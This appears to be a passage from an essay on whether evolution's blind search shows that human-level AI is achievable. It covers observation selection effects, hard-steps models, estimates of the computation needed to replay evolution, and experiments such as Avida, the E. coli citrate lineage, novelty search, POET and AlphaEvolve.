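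Both versions assume that human intelligence was not exceedingly hard for evolution to produce. Shulman and Bostrom test this assumption with two scenarios. In "Non-hard Intelligence", a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human brains, and evolution follows it on most planets with life. In "Hard Intelligence", there is no smooth path, and human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, by extraordinary luck. In both scenarios, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because evidence can be seen only where observers have evolved. We therefore can't tell from our existence alone which scenario is true, just as a reporter who interviews only lottery winners can't learn the odds of winning from them.

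The objection doesn't refute Moravec's premise that every ancestor was a viable organism, because that would be true on the lucky planet too. But the lineage there might have crossed fitness valleys through accidents that usually take billions of generations, and an engineer who tried to follow it couldn't count on the same accidents. So although the chain of ancestors shows that a route exists, a second search might not find it.

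Shulman and Bostrom also point out that the first version needs a further premise linking evolution to engineering. Even if intelligence was not very hard for evolution to produce, it might be hard for people to build, and any evidence that it isn't has to come from outside biology. A reader who is confident enough in engineers doesn't need the evolutionary argument, because engineers that capable could solve problems that blind search never would.

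### Whether existing counts as evidence

How much the selection effect weakens the evidence from evolution depends on whether a person's own existence is evidence about how many observers there are, which philosophers have not settled. Shulman and Bostrom compare two rules for reasoning about this with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in rooms 1 to 10 if it lands heads, or a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000 if it lands tails. One of these people, who knows all this, learns that she is in room 7. How likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

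Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption* (SSA), she should reason as if she were a random member of some class of observers, here the people in the rooms. Before she saw her room number, heads and tails were equally likely. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in one of the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only 1% are. Her room number therefore makes heads a hundred times as likely as tails.

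Under the *Self-Indication Assumption* (SIA), her existence also favours hypotheses with more observers. Before she sees her room number, tails is a hundred times as likely as heads, because it creates a hundred times as many people. Seeing the number exactly cancels that advantage, leaving her at even odds.

SSA confirms the objection. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, all of them find that intelligence evolved on their planet, so this observation doesn't distinguish the two scenarios. SIA instead strongly favours easy evolution. If easy evolution produces 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us, our existence multiplies the odds in its favour by 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Even if all the other evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepts SIA should still risk ten billion dollars to win a cent by betting that intelligence is not hard to evolve.

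SIA is difficult to trust because it settles a question about biology with hardly any biological evidence. Shulman and Bostrom note another problem, which is that under SIA, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us has to become certain of it. SIA also doesn't favour the view that intelligence evolves as easily as possible, because if intelligence usually appeared early in a planet's life, few civilisations would find that they had arrived as late as ours. People who reject SIA need evidence that the selection effect doesn't undermine, and the natural record contains some.

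### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Observers must find intelligence in their own line of ancestors, but they need not find it in other lines. *Convergent evolution*, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently, therefore provides evidence even under SSA. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with echolocation, which humans didn't need in order to evolve. Suppose echolocation appears on either 1% or 100% of planets like ours, and both hypotheses start out equally likely. Finding it on Earth makes the 100% hypothesis a hundred times as likely as the 1% hypothesis.

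The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large central nervous systems, good memories, visual communication and tool use. The crow lineage separated from ours about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose lineage separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and have some sense of number.

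In these cases, several lineages separately went from the first nervous systems to clever animals, which makes it much less likely that this route depended on one very improbable accident. It also supports the claim about small steps, because a route that several populations followed from the same starting point probably included few changes that greatly reduced fitness.

But all these lineages started with nervous systems, and the luck could have come before they split. Similarly, eyes evolved in many lineages and their anatomy varies widely, but they all use proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, inherited from a common ancestor. Something equally obscure in the ancestral worm may have made later intelligence possible.

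An octopus brain may also work in a way that can't be extended much further, as Shulman and Bostrom warn with a comparison to chess programs. No animal outside our own lineage has reached human abilities, so there might be an extremely hard step between crows and people. But the lack of a second example doesn't prove that such a step exists, because the first species to develop technology may keep others from following. Humans are now the dominant tool-users, and every other hominid is extinct.

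In a set of slides on the subject, Shulman listed three remaining explanations: human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, human intelligence may be a hard step beyond the level of a chimpanzee, crow or octopus, or the common ancestor may have had a brain design that was unusually easy to extend. Observers would find such a design on their own planet however rare it was. This last possibility is less of a problem for AI than it sounds, because engineers can inspect the neurons that evolved and don't need the same luck again. However, their simplified models may leave out whatever made those neurons special.

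### Hard steps and late arrival

Life took roughly four billion years to produce a technological species on Earth, and the warming Sun will make the planet uninhabitable in about another billion. In the 1980s, the physicist Brandon Carter argued that there is no obvious reason for these timescales to be similar, since the time intelligence typically needs depends on biology and a planet's lifetime depends on its star. If intelligence typically evolved much faster, we would expect to find ourselves earlier in the Earth's history. Carter concluded that it probably takes far longer than planets stay habitable, so it is rare and evolves only on the few planets where it happens unusually quickly.

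Carter's model assumes a few *hard steps*, each of which would normally take longer than the planet stays habitable. *Chance and purpose in the evolution of biospheres* explains that the model treats every other step as easy and too fast to affect the long-term pace. According to *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026), Carter's own candidates for hard steps included the origin of the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the development of the brain.

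The economist Robin Hanson used locks to explain a strange feature of the model, in a passage that Shulman and Bostrom quote. A burglar has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and on average they take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. Nearly everyone fails. In one example of a success, the three slowest locks took about 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. Their average times differ a hundredfold, but anyone who opened all three within the hour must have opened each of them quickly. Even a lock that normally takes a million years would take 0.2 or 0.3 hours in a successful attempt. So we can't tell from the fossil record how hard a hard step was.

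The time intelligence took to appear on Earth can limit how many hard steps its evolution required. The chance of completing n hard steps in order within a time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. Among planets that produce intelligence within a habitable period T, the share that have done so by time t is therefore (t/T)ⁿ. If the Earth has 1.1 billion of its 5.5 billion habitable years left, t/T is 0.8. With three hard steps, about half of the successful planets would finish as early as we did. With seven, 21% would, as Hanson found. With 20, about 1% would, and with 100, about two in ten billion.

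Thousands of lucky accidents spread evenly over the past few billion years would have left much less time at the end. If the model is right, most of evolution happened at an ordinary pace and needed luck at only a few points. Those lucky accidents are especially unlikely to be recent. If there were seven hard steps and the last was the appearance of humans, the chance that any of the other six fell within the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees is less than 1%.

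An AI engineer should care more about which evolutionary steps were hard than about how many there were. Computers run on electricity, so their builders don't have to reinvent the chemistry cells use to get energy. If evolution needed luck only to produce life and complex cells, that is no obstacle to AI, but it might be one if the brain needed luck too, as Carter's second candidate implies.

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) questions whether there were any hard steps. It proposes that the Earth's surface was at first unsuitable for complex cells and animals as well as for people. Conditions such as the amount of oxygen changed over billions of years, and each change made new kinds of life possible, which then evolved fairly quickly. On this view, humans arrived "on time". Mills told Reuters that hard steps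 "may not actually exist", as quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Intelligent life may be more likely to exist on other planets*. In a summary, Cowing (2025) adds that the biosphere may last between half a billion and 1.5 billion more years. If it lasts only half a billion more, even 20 hard steps would leave about 12% of successful planets as early as ours, so the limit on the number of hard steps is less strict than it seems.

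In *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, Watson still finds Carter's model attractive, though he accepts that late arrival could have other explanations, such as a long series of innovations that each take time but follow one another predictably. But hard steps would also be a simple explanation for why astronomers have found no sign of intelligent life elsewhere. Telescopes may eventually help decide whether there were hard steps. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, reports that without them, the atmospheres of Earth-like planets should show the full range from the early Earth's to today's.

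The reassessment is a coherent alternative, though the evidence so far doesn't settle whether it is right. If it is, it removes one reason to think intelligence is rare, but it also weakens comparisons of speed like Moravec's. If a lack of oxygen held a lineage back for a billion years, that time was not spent on a search for better brains, and no amount of foresight would have shortened it. The length of evolutionary history would then be due more to geology than to the slowness of blind search.

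### What it would cost to run evolution again

Counting computation instead of years partly avoids that problem. The usual unit is the *FLOP*, one arithmetic operation by a computer. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that each of the 10¹⁹ insects alive today has 100,000 neurons, as a fruit fly does, and multiplied the total by ten to cover other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating each neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second with the simplest single-neuron models, over a billion with detailed ones, and as few as one with models that lump neurons together. They estimated that a computer would need between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations *per second* to simulate a billion years of this neural activity in one year.

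Multiplying that range by the 30 million seconds in a year gives a total of roughly 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. The low end appears to be a mistake, because simulating 10²⁵ neurons over a billion years at one operation per neuron per second would take 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, a thousand times more.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, reached almost the same number by a different method. She used evolution as one of six reference points for estimating how much computation might be needed to train AI powerful enough to transform the economy. She assumed that the typical ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that a nematode's nervous system performs 10,000 operations per second. With 10²¹ such animals alive at any time, the total is 10²⁵ operations per second. Nervous systems have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds, which gives 10⁴¹ FLOP. She centered her estimate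 there, with a wide spread, and wrote that she had spent less time on it than on her other reference points.

Other choices about what to include give very different totals. *Why We Do Not Evolve Software* (2018) counts DNA copying in all cells, not just neuron activity.

| Estimate | What it counts | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | animal nervous systems, mostly tiny | 10⁴¹ |
| Shulman and Bostrom, from their cheapest neuron model | 10²⁵ neurons for a billion years | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
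| Shulman and Bostrom, from their most detailed model | the same neurons | 3 × 10⁵¹ |
| *Why We Do Not Evolve Software* | DNA copying in all cells for three billion years | 10⁴⁸ |
| the same, with protein synthesis and related work | all cells | 10⁵⁰ |

None of these totals includes the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. Sempere (2022) objected in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* that a neuron's behaviour depends on what the animal senses, so a replay would have to simulate the surroundings too. A world like the one in the video game Minecraft might need little computation, while a planet with a realistic atmosphere could need many times more than the neurons. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that a graphics card for each human-sized creature might be enough. Ten billion cards would perform about 5 × 10²⁴ operations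 per second, half of what Cotra assigned to the brains, so adding them would barely change an estimate this rough. Shulman and Bostrom thought an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than an imitation of nature.

All the estimates also assume that simulating evolution on one planet would be enough to produce intelligence. If intelligence was as hard to evolve as the selection effect allows, most simulations would end without it, and the computation required would be multiplied by the number of planets simulated.

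### The gap between evolution and a training run

For comparison, the largest training run for which the research organisation Epoch AI had published an estimate by September 2025 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. By Cotra's figures, all animals' nervous systems together perform that many operations in 50 seconds, and the whole of evolution took about 2 × 10¹⁴ times as many. Several differences besides designers' ability to look ahead contribute to this gap, so it does not measure the advantage of foresight alone.

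Much of natural selection had nothing to do with intelligence. It also acted on immune systems, digestion and camouflage, and it often worked against intelligence because large brains use energy and slow growth. Populations grew as large as their food supply allowed, whether or not the extra animals helped intelligence evolve. Shulman and Bostrom thought that avoiding such waste could reduce the search needed by a factor of 10^5, 10^10 or even 10^25, but found no good basis for choosing between these numbers. A breeder can avoid much of this waste without predicting anything about untested designs, by keeping a smaller herd and testing only for the trait she wants.

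The two totals also cover different kinds of work. The total for evolution includes every failed lineage, while the total for training covers one successful run and leaves out earlier experiments and the researchers' thinking. If a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, as Cotra assumes, ten thousand researchers perform 3 × 10²⁷ operations in ten years, six times as many as the training run. Including their thinking would still shrink the 10¹⁴-fold gap between the totals only about sevenfold.

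Comparing AI training with a single human lifetime reverses the result. Cotra calculated that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations from birth to the age of 32. The largest training run used 500 times as many, so the model looks less efficient than the person. But this count leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that improved the brain before birth. The two comparisons give opposite results because only the first includes evolution, and neither isolates the skill of the designer.

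Language models have an inheritance too. They learn from text by people whose brains evolved over that same period and who drew on thousands of years of culture. A physics textbook contains the results of centuries of experiments, and a model can learn them without repeating any. Some of evolution's 10⁴¹ operations therefore helped to produce the text that models learn from. The designers deserve credit for recognising that text was worth using, but they didn't produce the knowledge in it. Nobody knows how much computation they would need to reach similar abilities without any product of human minds, so we can't correct the comparison for this inheritance.

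The resulting abilities aren't the same either. A language model can write a program, which no crow can do, but a crow controls a body, finds its own food and raises its young. Still, Cotra gives some reason to think that training particular skills takes much less computation than evolving them. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, less than a second's worth of evolution. If training were no more efficient than natural selection, the program should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals with neurons. This is good evidence that engineers don't have to repeat evolution's whole search to get useful abilities. To find out how much of the reduction comes from foresight, they would have to run two searches with the same goal, starting design and data, and use predictions in only one.

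## Experiments in which evolution runs without foresight

Researchers can run blind evolutionary searches small enough to record every step, although they cannot rerun the evolution of the brain. Some use computer programs that copy themselves, and others use bacteria, which they can freeze and revive years later. In both kinds of experiment, they can change one condition, such as whether intermediate designs receive any reward, and see whether the search still succeeds.

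### Programs that earn processor time

Avida is a simulated world of small computer programs. Each program is a loop of instructions drawn from a set of 26 and runs on its own simulated processor. It reproduces by copying itself one instruction at a time, and copying errors sometimes change, delete or insert an instruction. Space is limited and each new program replaces an old one, so the programs that copy themselves fastest take over.

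A program can speed itself up by computing a logic function on 32-digit binary numbers it reads from its surroundings. The hardest of the nine functions, EQU, compares two numbers digit by digit and returns a 1 where they match and a 0 where they differ. The program gets no speedup for an answer with even one wrong digit. The only logic operation in the instruction set is NAND, which returns a 0 if both inputs are 1 and a 1 otherwise. EQU takes at least five NANDs, plus instructions to move the intermediate results around, and the shortest version the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions.

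In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) started each population with 3,600 copies of a program that could reproduce but couldn't compute anything. Fifteen of its 50 instructions did the copying and the other 35 did nothing. In 50 populations, programs got extra processor time for performing any of nine functions. Each of the two easiest functions doubled a program's processor time, and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. Because the rewards multiplied together, a program that performed the eight simpler functions got about a million times as much processor time as an equally long program that performed none.

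EQU evolved in 23 of these 50 populations. It evolved in none of another 50 in which only EQU earned a reward. The second group tried more designs, an average of about 21 million per population compared with 12 million, because their programs were shorter and reproduced faster. But there are more than 10⁷⁰ possible programs of 50 instructions, so the extra trials made no difference. Random programs rarely do anything useful. Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues (2017), in *The genotype-phenotype map of an evolving digital organism*, had to generate 1.5 billion programs of 100 instructions to find 1,000 that could copy themselves, and none of the 1,000 could compute even the simplest function.

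Lenski and colleagues also removed the reward for one or two of the simpler functions at a time, testing all 36 combinations with ten populations each. EQU evolved in 124 of these 360 populations (34%), and at least once under every set of rewards. So evolving EQU required rewards for some simpler functions, but not for any particular one.

### Steps that made things worse

Avida keeps a complete record of every program's ancestors. In one population traced in full, EQU appeared at the 111th change along the surviving line of descent. Of those changes, 45 were helpful, 48 had no effect and 18 were harmful. Most of the harmful changes reduced the program's rate of reproduction by less than 3%, but two reduced it by more than half.

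One of these two came immediately before EQU and destroyed the program's ability to compute NAND. Only two programs had this damaged design, and the next mutation in one of their descendants produced EQU. To test whether the damage had simply been carried along by a lucky mutation, the researchers reversed it in the program that had just gained EQU. The program could no longer compute EQU, which showed that it needed both changes.

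The same test gave the same result in three of the 23 successful populations. In *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones*, Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013) blocked every harmful mutation in some Avida populations, and these ended up less fit than populations without the restriction. A software team follows the same rule if it rejects every change that lowers a test score.

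The valleys these programs crossed were narrow, though, and Avida's high mutation rate makes crossing them unusually easy. In *Evolution*, a commentary on the EQU experiment, Barton and Zuidema (2003) point out that the experiment's mutation rate is far higher than that of most real organisms. Any particular replacement of one instruction by another happens about once in 10,000 copies, whereas the earlier valley-crossing calculation assumed one error in 100 million births. Since a crossing takes two mutations, a rate 10,000 times higher makes the right pair about 100 million times as common. Avida therefore doesn't show that blind search can cross the same valleys at the mutation rates of ordinary organisms, or that it can cross wide ones at any realistic rate.

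### The choice of rewards

One objection is that the experimenters arranged for EQU to evolve by rewarding the functions it builds on. In the program they traced, 35 instructions were essential to EQU when it first appeared, and 22 of them were also essential to simpler functions. Lenski and colleagues anticipated the charge that they had "stacked the deck" and replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediates. That is a good reply to someone who doubts that mutation and selection can build anything complex. But the experiment shows only that blind search can often find a complex design if useful steps lead towards it. It doesn't show whether such steps lead to highly capable AI.

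The biologist Francisco Ayala went further, telling O'Neill (2003), in *Digital Evolution*, that computers "can give you only what you put in". This is too strong, because the researchers supplied the rewards but none of the programs that earned them, and the 23 populations reached EQU by very different routes, which took between 51 and 721 changes. However, choosing the rewards does take some foresight, even though the search itself is blind. Someone who knows that EQU can be built from simpler functions can reward those functions and leave the rest to chance.

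Penalizing a simpler function can sometimes help evolution improve a more complex one. Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski (2015), in *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms*, began with a program that used many of the same instructions for EQU and for a simpler function, AND. They rewarded EQU and took processor time away from programs that computed AND. The populations that improved most at EQU had lost AND, which had been a useful part of the design but had become an obstacle to improving it. Without the penalty, their route would have led through a valley of less fit programs. The penalty changed the landscape enough for them to cross.

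### Parasites in place of a reward scale

Experimenters don't have to rank the functions by difficulty themselves. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) gave Avida programs the same resource for any of the nine functions, however difficult. They added parasites, also self-copying programs, to half of the populations. A parasite could infect a host only if the two computed at least one function in common, and it then took 80% of the host's processor time.

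EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 host populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without. A host could escape infection by switching to a function that the parasites couldn't compute, and the first switch was nearly always to another easy function. Parasites often kept four or five functions at once and could still infect hosts of the old kinds, which stopped hosts and parasites from going back and forth between two easy functions forever. Because parasites already covered the easy functions, hosts were safer with harder ones.

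When the researchers removed the parasites halfway through, the hosts ended up with simpler functions than hosts that kept theirs. A fixed mixture of parasites taken from the middle of an earlier run pushed hosts towards harder functions, but less far than parasites that kept evolving in response. The hosts also became better at changing. Single mutations that swapped one function for another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites as in hosts that had evolved without them.

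The researchers still chose the nine functions and the rule for infection, but no one had to decide that XOR, for example, was a good step toward EQU. Competition favored harder functions once the easy ones stopped being safe, so rivals as well as a planner can produce a series of viable steps.

### The bacteria that learned to use citrate

Lenski also started the longest experiment of this kind with living organisms. In 1988, his laboratory founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single strain. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh liquid, where it grows until its food, the sugar glucose, runs out. The liquid also contains about twelve molecules of citrate for each molecule of glucose. *E. coli* can't normally live on citrate when oxygen is present, so most of the potential food went unused.

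After about 31,500 generations, or about 15 years, a few cells in one population could use citrate weakly. Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, traced how this ability evolved. The bacterium already had a gene for importing citrate, but the gene was inactive when oxygen was present. A copying error duplicated a stretch of DNA and put one copy of the gene next to a switch that works with oxygen. This hardly helped at first. When the researchers built the new arrangement into a related strain, its cells took more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out to start growing on citrate, but the experiment moved cells to fresh medium every 24 hours. Later mutations, including extra copies of the arrangement, greatly strengthened the ability. By about 33,000 generations, citrate users had become dominant and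 the population had grown several times larger.

The wait may have been long because the duplication was extremely rare at any time, or because other mutations had to occur first. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, tested this by reviving frozen ancestors and letting them evolve again. He found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original strain, or among nine trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Replays started from 270 samples across the population's history produced 17 citrate users. These came from 13 of the samples, all from generation 20,000 or later.

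A later experiment cast some doubt on whether this design became reachable only after thousands of generations of preparation. In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) put the key change into strains from different generations and measured how well they competed. In the original strain, the change appeared to give an advantage of about 1%, close to the smallest difference the test could detect. In a strain nearly identical to the first citrate user, the advantage was 2.4%. But the change was harmful in 11 of 23 strains from the generations between, and in five of those 11 it cut competitiveness by more than 20%.

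So the first step towards citrate was probably viable on the first day. But early on, other mutations improved growth on glucose by much more, and any cell with a 1% advantage from citrate would have lost out to cells that had them. Some of those mutations also made the citrate step harmful. Weak citrate users could survive long enough to improve only after the easy gains on glucose had run out, and only in a line where the step was still beneficial. One of the preparing mutations spread for an unrelated reason. According to *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, it helped cells grow on acetate, and later helped keep the first citrate users from dying out.

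Moravec's argument needs every step to be viable, but this experiment suggests that each step must also survive competition from the other steps available at the time, including ones that lead to little further improvement. An engineer who could foresee the value of using citrate would protect the weak version of the trait until it worked. Natural selection had no way to do so, and eleven of the twelve populations never evolved the ability to grow on citrate.

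The difficulty of the step also depended on the experiment's daily routine. In their letter *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, Minnich and Hovde (2025) dispute how biologists have interpreted the single success. Their group had selected directly for growth on citrate, leaving cells with it for much longer, and obtained citrate users within about a hundred generations. The group needed only a test in which a weak ability to use citrate gave cells an advantage, and did not have to predict which mutation would work.

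### When aiming at the goal makes it harder to reach

Selecting directly for the goal helped with citrate, but it can also hinder a search. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley showed this in 2011 with simulated robots in mazes. A small neural network steered each robot, and evolution changed the networks at random. In one version, the networks whose robots finished closest to the exit had the most offspring. One hard maze had a dead end near the exit, and the only route to the exit first led away from it. With this selection rule, robots kept ending up in the dead end, and only 3 of 40 runs solved the maze.

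Lehman and Stanley then ignored the exit and rewarded robots for finishing where few others had, a method they called *novelty search*. Once many robots had reached the dead end, going there earned no reward, so the search spread to other parts of the maze. Novelty search solved the maze in 39 of 40 runs.

Selecting robots for closeness to the exit amounts to predicting that the closest ones are on the way to a solution, and in this maze that was a bad prediction. Someone with a map would have beaten both methods, so the experiment isn't evidence against foresight. It does show that progress on an obvious measure can lead away from the goal, which was the fear behind the first-step fallacy. Novelty search also benefited from the walls, which limited where robots could finish. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall so that robots could wander off indefinitely, novelty search lost most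 of its advantage.

POET, a program that Rui Wang, Lehman, Jeff Clune and Stanley built at Uber in 2019, generates its own intermediate steps. It trains simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses, starting with nearly flat ground. It then makes altered copies of the courses, with rougher ground, wider gaps or taller stumps, and keeps those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. From time to time it tries each walker on the other courses and replaces a course's current walker if another does better there.

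POET eventually produced very difficult courses along with walkers that could cross them. New walkers trained from scratch on those courses with the same learning method failed. Some learned to stop in front of an obstacle because trying to cross it usually ended in a fall. The team also tried the sensible engineering approach of raising the difficulty gradually from flat ground to the target course, but with a similar amount of computation, this didn't solve the hardest courses either.

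The walkers that succeeded had often taken detours. In one run, a walker on flat ground shuffled along on one knee, which worked well enough that small changes didn't improve it. Its descendant was moved to a course with stumps and had to stand up to get over them. When the descendant returned to the flat course, it was faster than the walker that had stayed, and replaced it. Learning to stand probably required changes that made a walker worse on flat ground but better among the stumps. The comparison covers only one kind of planned series, and a teacher who knew about the knee problem might have included stumps from the start.

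### The same picture from two kinds of network

A blind search may also produce a design with a different internal structure. Stanley's group ran a website called Picbreeder, where visitors saw pictures made by small neural networks and chose the ones they liked. The site mutated the chosen networks to make new pictures, and later visitors could continue from pictures that earlier visitors had evolved. Selection wasn't blind, since people chose the pictures, but they usually had no final picture in mind. One well-known picture of a car descended from a picture of an alien face, whose eyes became the wheels.

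In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley compared some of these networks with ones they trained directly to draw the same pictures. Training used gradients, which show how to adjust every connection at once. The pictures looked almost identical, but changing single connections affected them differently. In the evolved network for a skull, changing one connection could open and close the mouth. Similar changes to the trained network tended to distort unrelated parts of the picture together.

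The researchers call the trained structure "fractured" because the network handles one feature in several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" because features that should be independent affect each other. They suggest that large AI models may have the same defect, which would make it harder for them to learn new things or build on what they know. If so, gradients help a designer reach a goal quickly but leave a worse starting point for the next one.

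Whether this extends to large models is disputed. Training a network on a single image of a skull doesn't push it to represent the mouth as a separate feature, because the mouth never moves. A language model trains on billions of sentences that combine the same words and facts in different ways, which may push it towards reusable parts. Many researchers expect internal structure to improve as models grow, a view the paper calls "representational optimism". The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of having no goal. The Picbreeder networks started small and grew, and people kept the ones that led to interesting variations, so the neat structure may be due to either of these instead. And since both networks produce equally good pictures, the tidier one's advantage lies in what it could learn next, which matters only if training can't easily repair the other.

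### From these searches to AI development

In AI development, benchmarks, customers and investors play the role that rewards play in Avida. No one chose them as steps toward highly capable AI. They might work like the rewards for simpler logic functions, whose parts turned out to be useful for EQU. Or they might work like rewarding closeness to the exit in the maze, where the score rose until the search got stuck. To find out which is happening in AI, researchers have to check whether methods that proved useful on earlier tasks became working parts of later systems.

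Trials also differ enormously in the resources they require. Each Avida population that received all the rewards tried about 12 million programs, and more than half of those populations still did not evolve EQU. A developer can test millions of small programs, but no laboratory can train 12 million large models. A good prediction becomes more valuable as each trial requires more resources, but none of these experiments measures how much it saves.

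## Experiments that set informed search against blind search

To measure how much prediction shortens a search, researchers must give two searches the same task and let only one use knowledge about it. Such clean tests are rare because few laboratories will fund a search they expect to do worse. Most experiments instead compare a search that uses some knowledge with one that uses less. Researchers have made such comparisons with people, proteins and computer programs.

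### A wheel that improved without a theory

In 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues had people in chains of five take turns improving a wheel that rolled down a sloping track. The wheel had four spokes with a sliding weight on each, and the aim was to get it down the track as quickly as possible. Each person had five tries, and the next person saw the last two wheels and their speeds before starting.

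A wheel rolls faster when its weights are close to the hub, because it takes less energy to spin. But a weight further out near the top gives the wheel a push at the start as it falls. The fastest wheels balance these two effects, so the rule "move the weights inwards" is only partly correct.

Participants also had to predict which of two wheels would be faster. The wheels improved along the chains, but the predictions didn't. People kept what worked and varied it, and improvements accumulated although nobody could explain them. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* also concludes from this line of research that selectively copying successful solutions is enough for technology to improve.

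In other chains, each participant also passed on a written theory of how the wheel worked, but these chains improved no faster. Most of the theories covered only one of the two effects, and people who received one tried a narrower range of wheels and learned less about the other effect. They were like the designer who never touches 20 of the 100 switches because of a theory that they don't matter.

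The experiment shows that bad theories can be worse than none, but it doesn't test good ones. Someone who knew the physics of both effects could have calculated a nearly ideal wheel before the first try. The participants also chose their changes on hunches, so they weren't searching blindly. People can have useful hunches that don't show up in a prediction test.

Researchers also disagree about how far the result extends. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* describes two camps. One credits complex technology to copying over generations, and the other thinks people need to reason about how things work. Each camp has run its own version of the wheel task. *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* reports that another study with the same set-up found that understanding did help.

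Understanding probably matters more when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that someone who copies a technique without knowing why it works will struggle to adapt it if the usual materials run out or an old tool has to do a new job. In the wheel chains, the track never changed, so a copied wheel always worked as well as it had before.

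### Fewer proteins to test

In directed evolution, a laboratory makes random changes to the gene for a protein, measures how well each variant does its job, and starts the next round from the best one. A protein of 300 amino acids has 5,700 possible single changes and about 16 million possible pairs of changes. *Low-N Protein Activity Optimization with FolDE* reports that a traditional campaign involves thousands to millions of variants. By contrast, EVOLVEpro, which uses a learned model to choose the variants, improved five proteins with as few as 16 variants per round.

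The model's predictions can come from a protein language model or from variants the laboratory has already measured. A protein language model is a neural network that learns from databases of natural proteins how likely a sequence is to occur in nature, and sequences it rates as more likely tend to work better. *Active learning-assisted directed evolution* (Yang, Lal and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses measured variants. It trains several networks on the measurements so far, then proposes some variants that should do well and others whose performance the networks can't yet predict.

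*Cell-Free Protein Synthesis as a Method to Rapidly Screen Machine Learning-Generated Protease* reports a trial of this method on an enzyme that cuts other proteins. The networks received only the amino acid at each position and the speed of each variant, with no information about the amino acids' chemistry. The researchers then tested ten proposed variants in one region of the enzyme and 32 in another, and both the average and the best performance improved. A search can therefore gain some foresight from its own earlier trials, without an outside theory.

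The drop from a million variants to 16 doesn't measure the speed-up, because the campaigns worked on different proteins and laboratories with a quick, cheap test will use it more often. A fairer comparison needs a protein whose variants researchers have already measured, so that they can replay the search on a computer with and without a model. *Recent advances on protein engineering for improved stability* describes one such replay, in which the model led to fitter proteins. Better prior knowledge seems to help further. In *Efficient, Few-shot Directed Evolution with Energy Rank Alignment*, Ibarraran, Chennakesavalu and colleagues (2026) adapted a large protein language model to the task and report that the adapted model needed fewer measurements than competing methods.

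For many proteins, no quick test exists and a laboratory can measure only a few dozen variants. Random search is hopeless there unless helpful changes are common, so whether the project is feasible can depend on having a good model. In such cases foresight extends what small steps can achieve, as well as speeding them up. But the protein language models learned from databases of proteins that natural selection produced through billions of years of blind search, so the 16 variants per round are only part of the search behind the results.

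### A language model in place of random mutation

Computer programs are easier to study than proteins because a machine can test thousands of them unattended. FunSearch, a system from Google DeepMind, combined a language model with evolution to look for new mathematical constructions. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe its more powerful successor, which works in a loop:

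1. A person writes a scoring program and a rough first solution, and marks which parts of the code may change.
2. The system picks a stored program as the parent and a few others as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt along with their scores.
3. A language model proposes new code to replace part of the parent.
4. The system runs the changed program, starting with quick tests and moving to slower ones only if the results are promising.
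5. It stores the new program with its scores and returns to the second step.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection. Selection works in much the same way in AlphaEvolve as in Avida. The main difference is in the third step, where AlphaEvolve's changes come from a model that has learned from a lot of code and can use the results of earlier attempts, while Avida's come from random copying errors.

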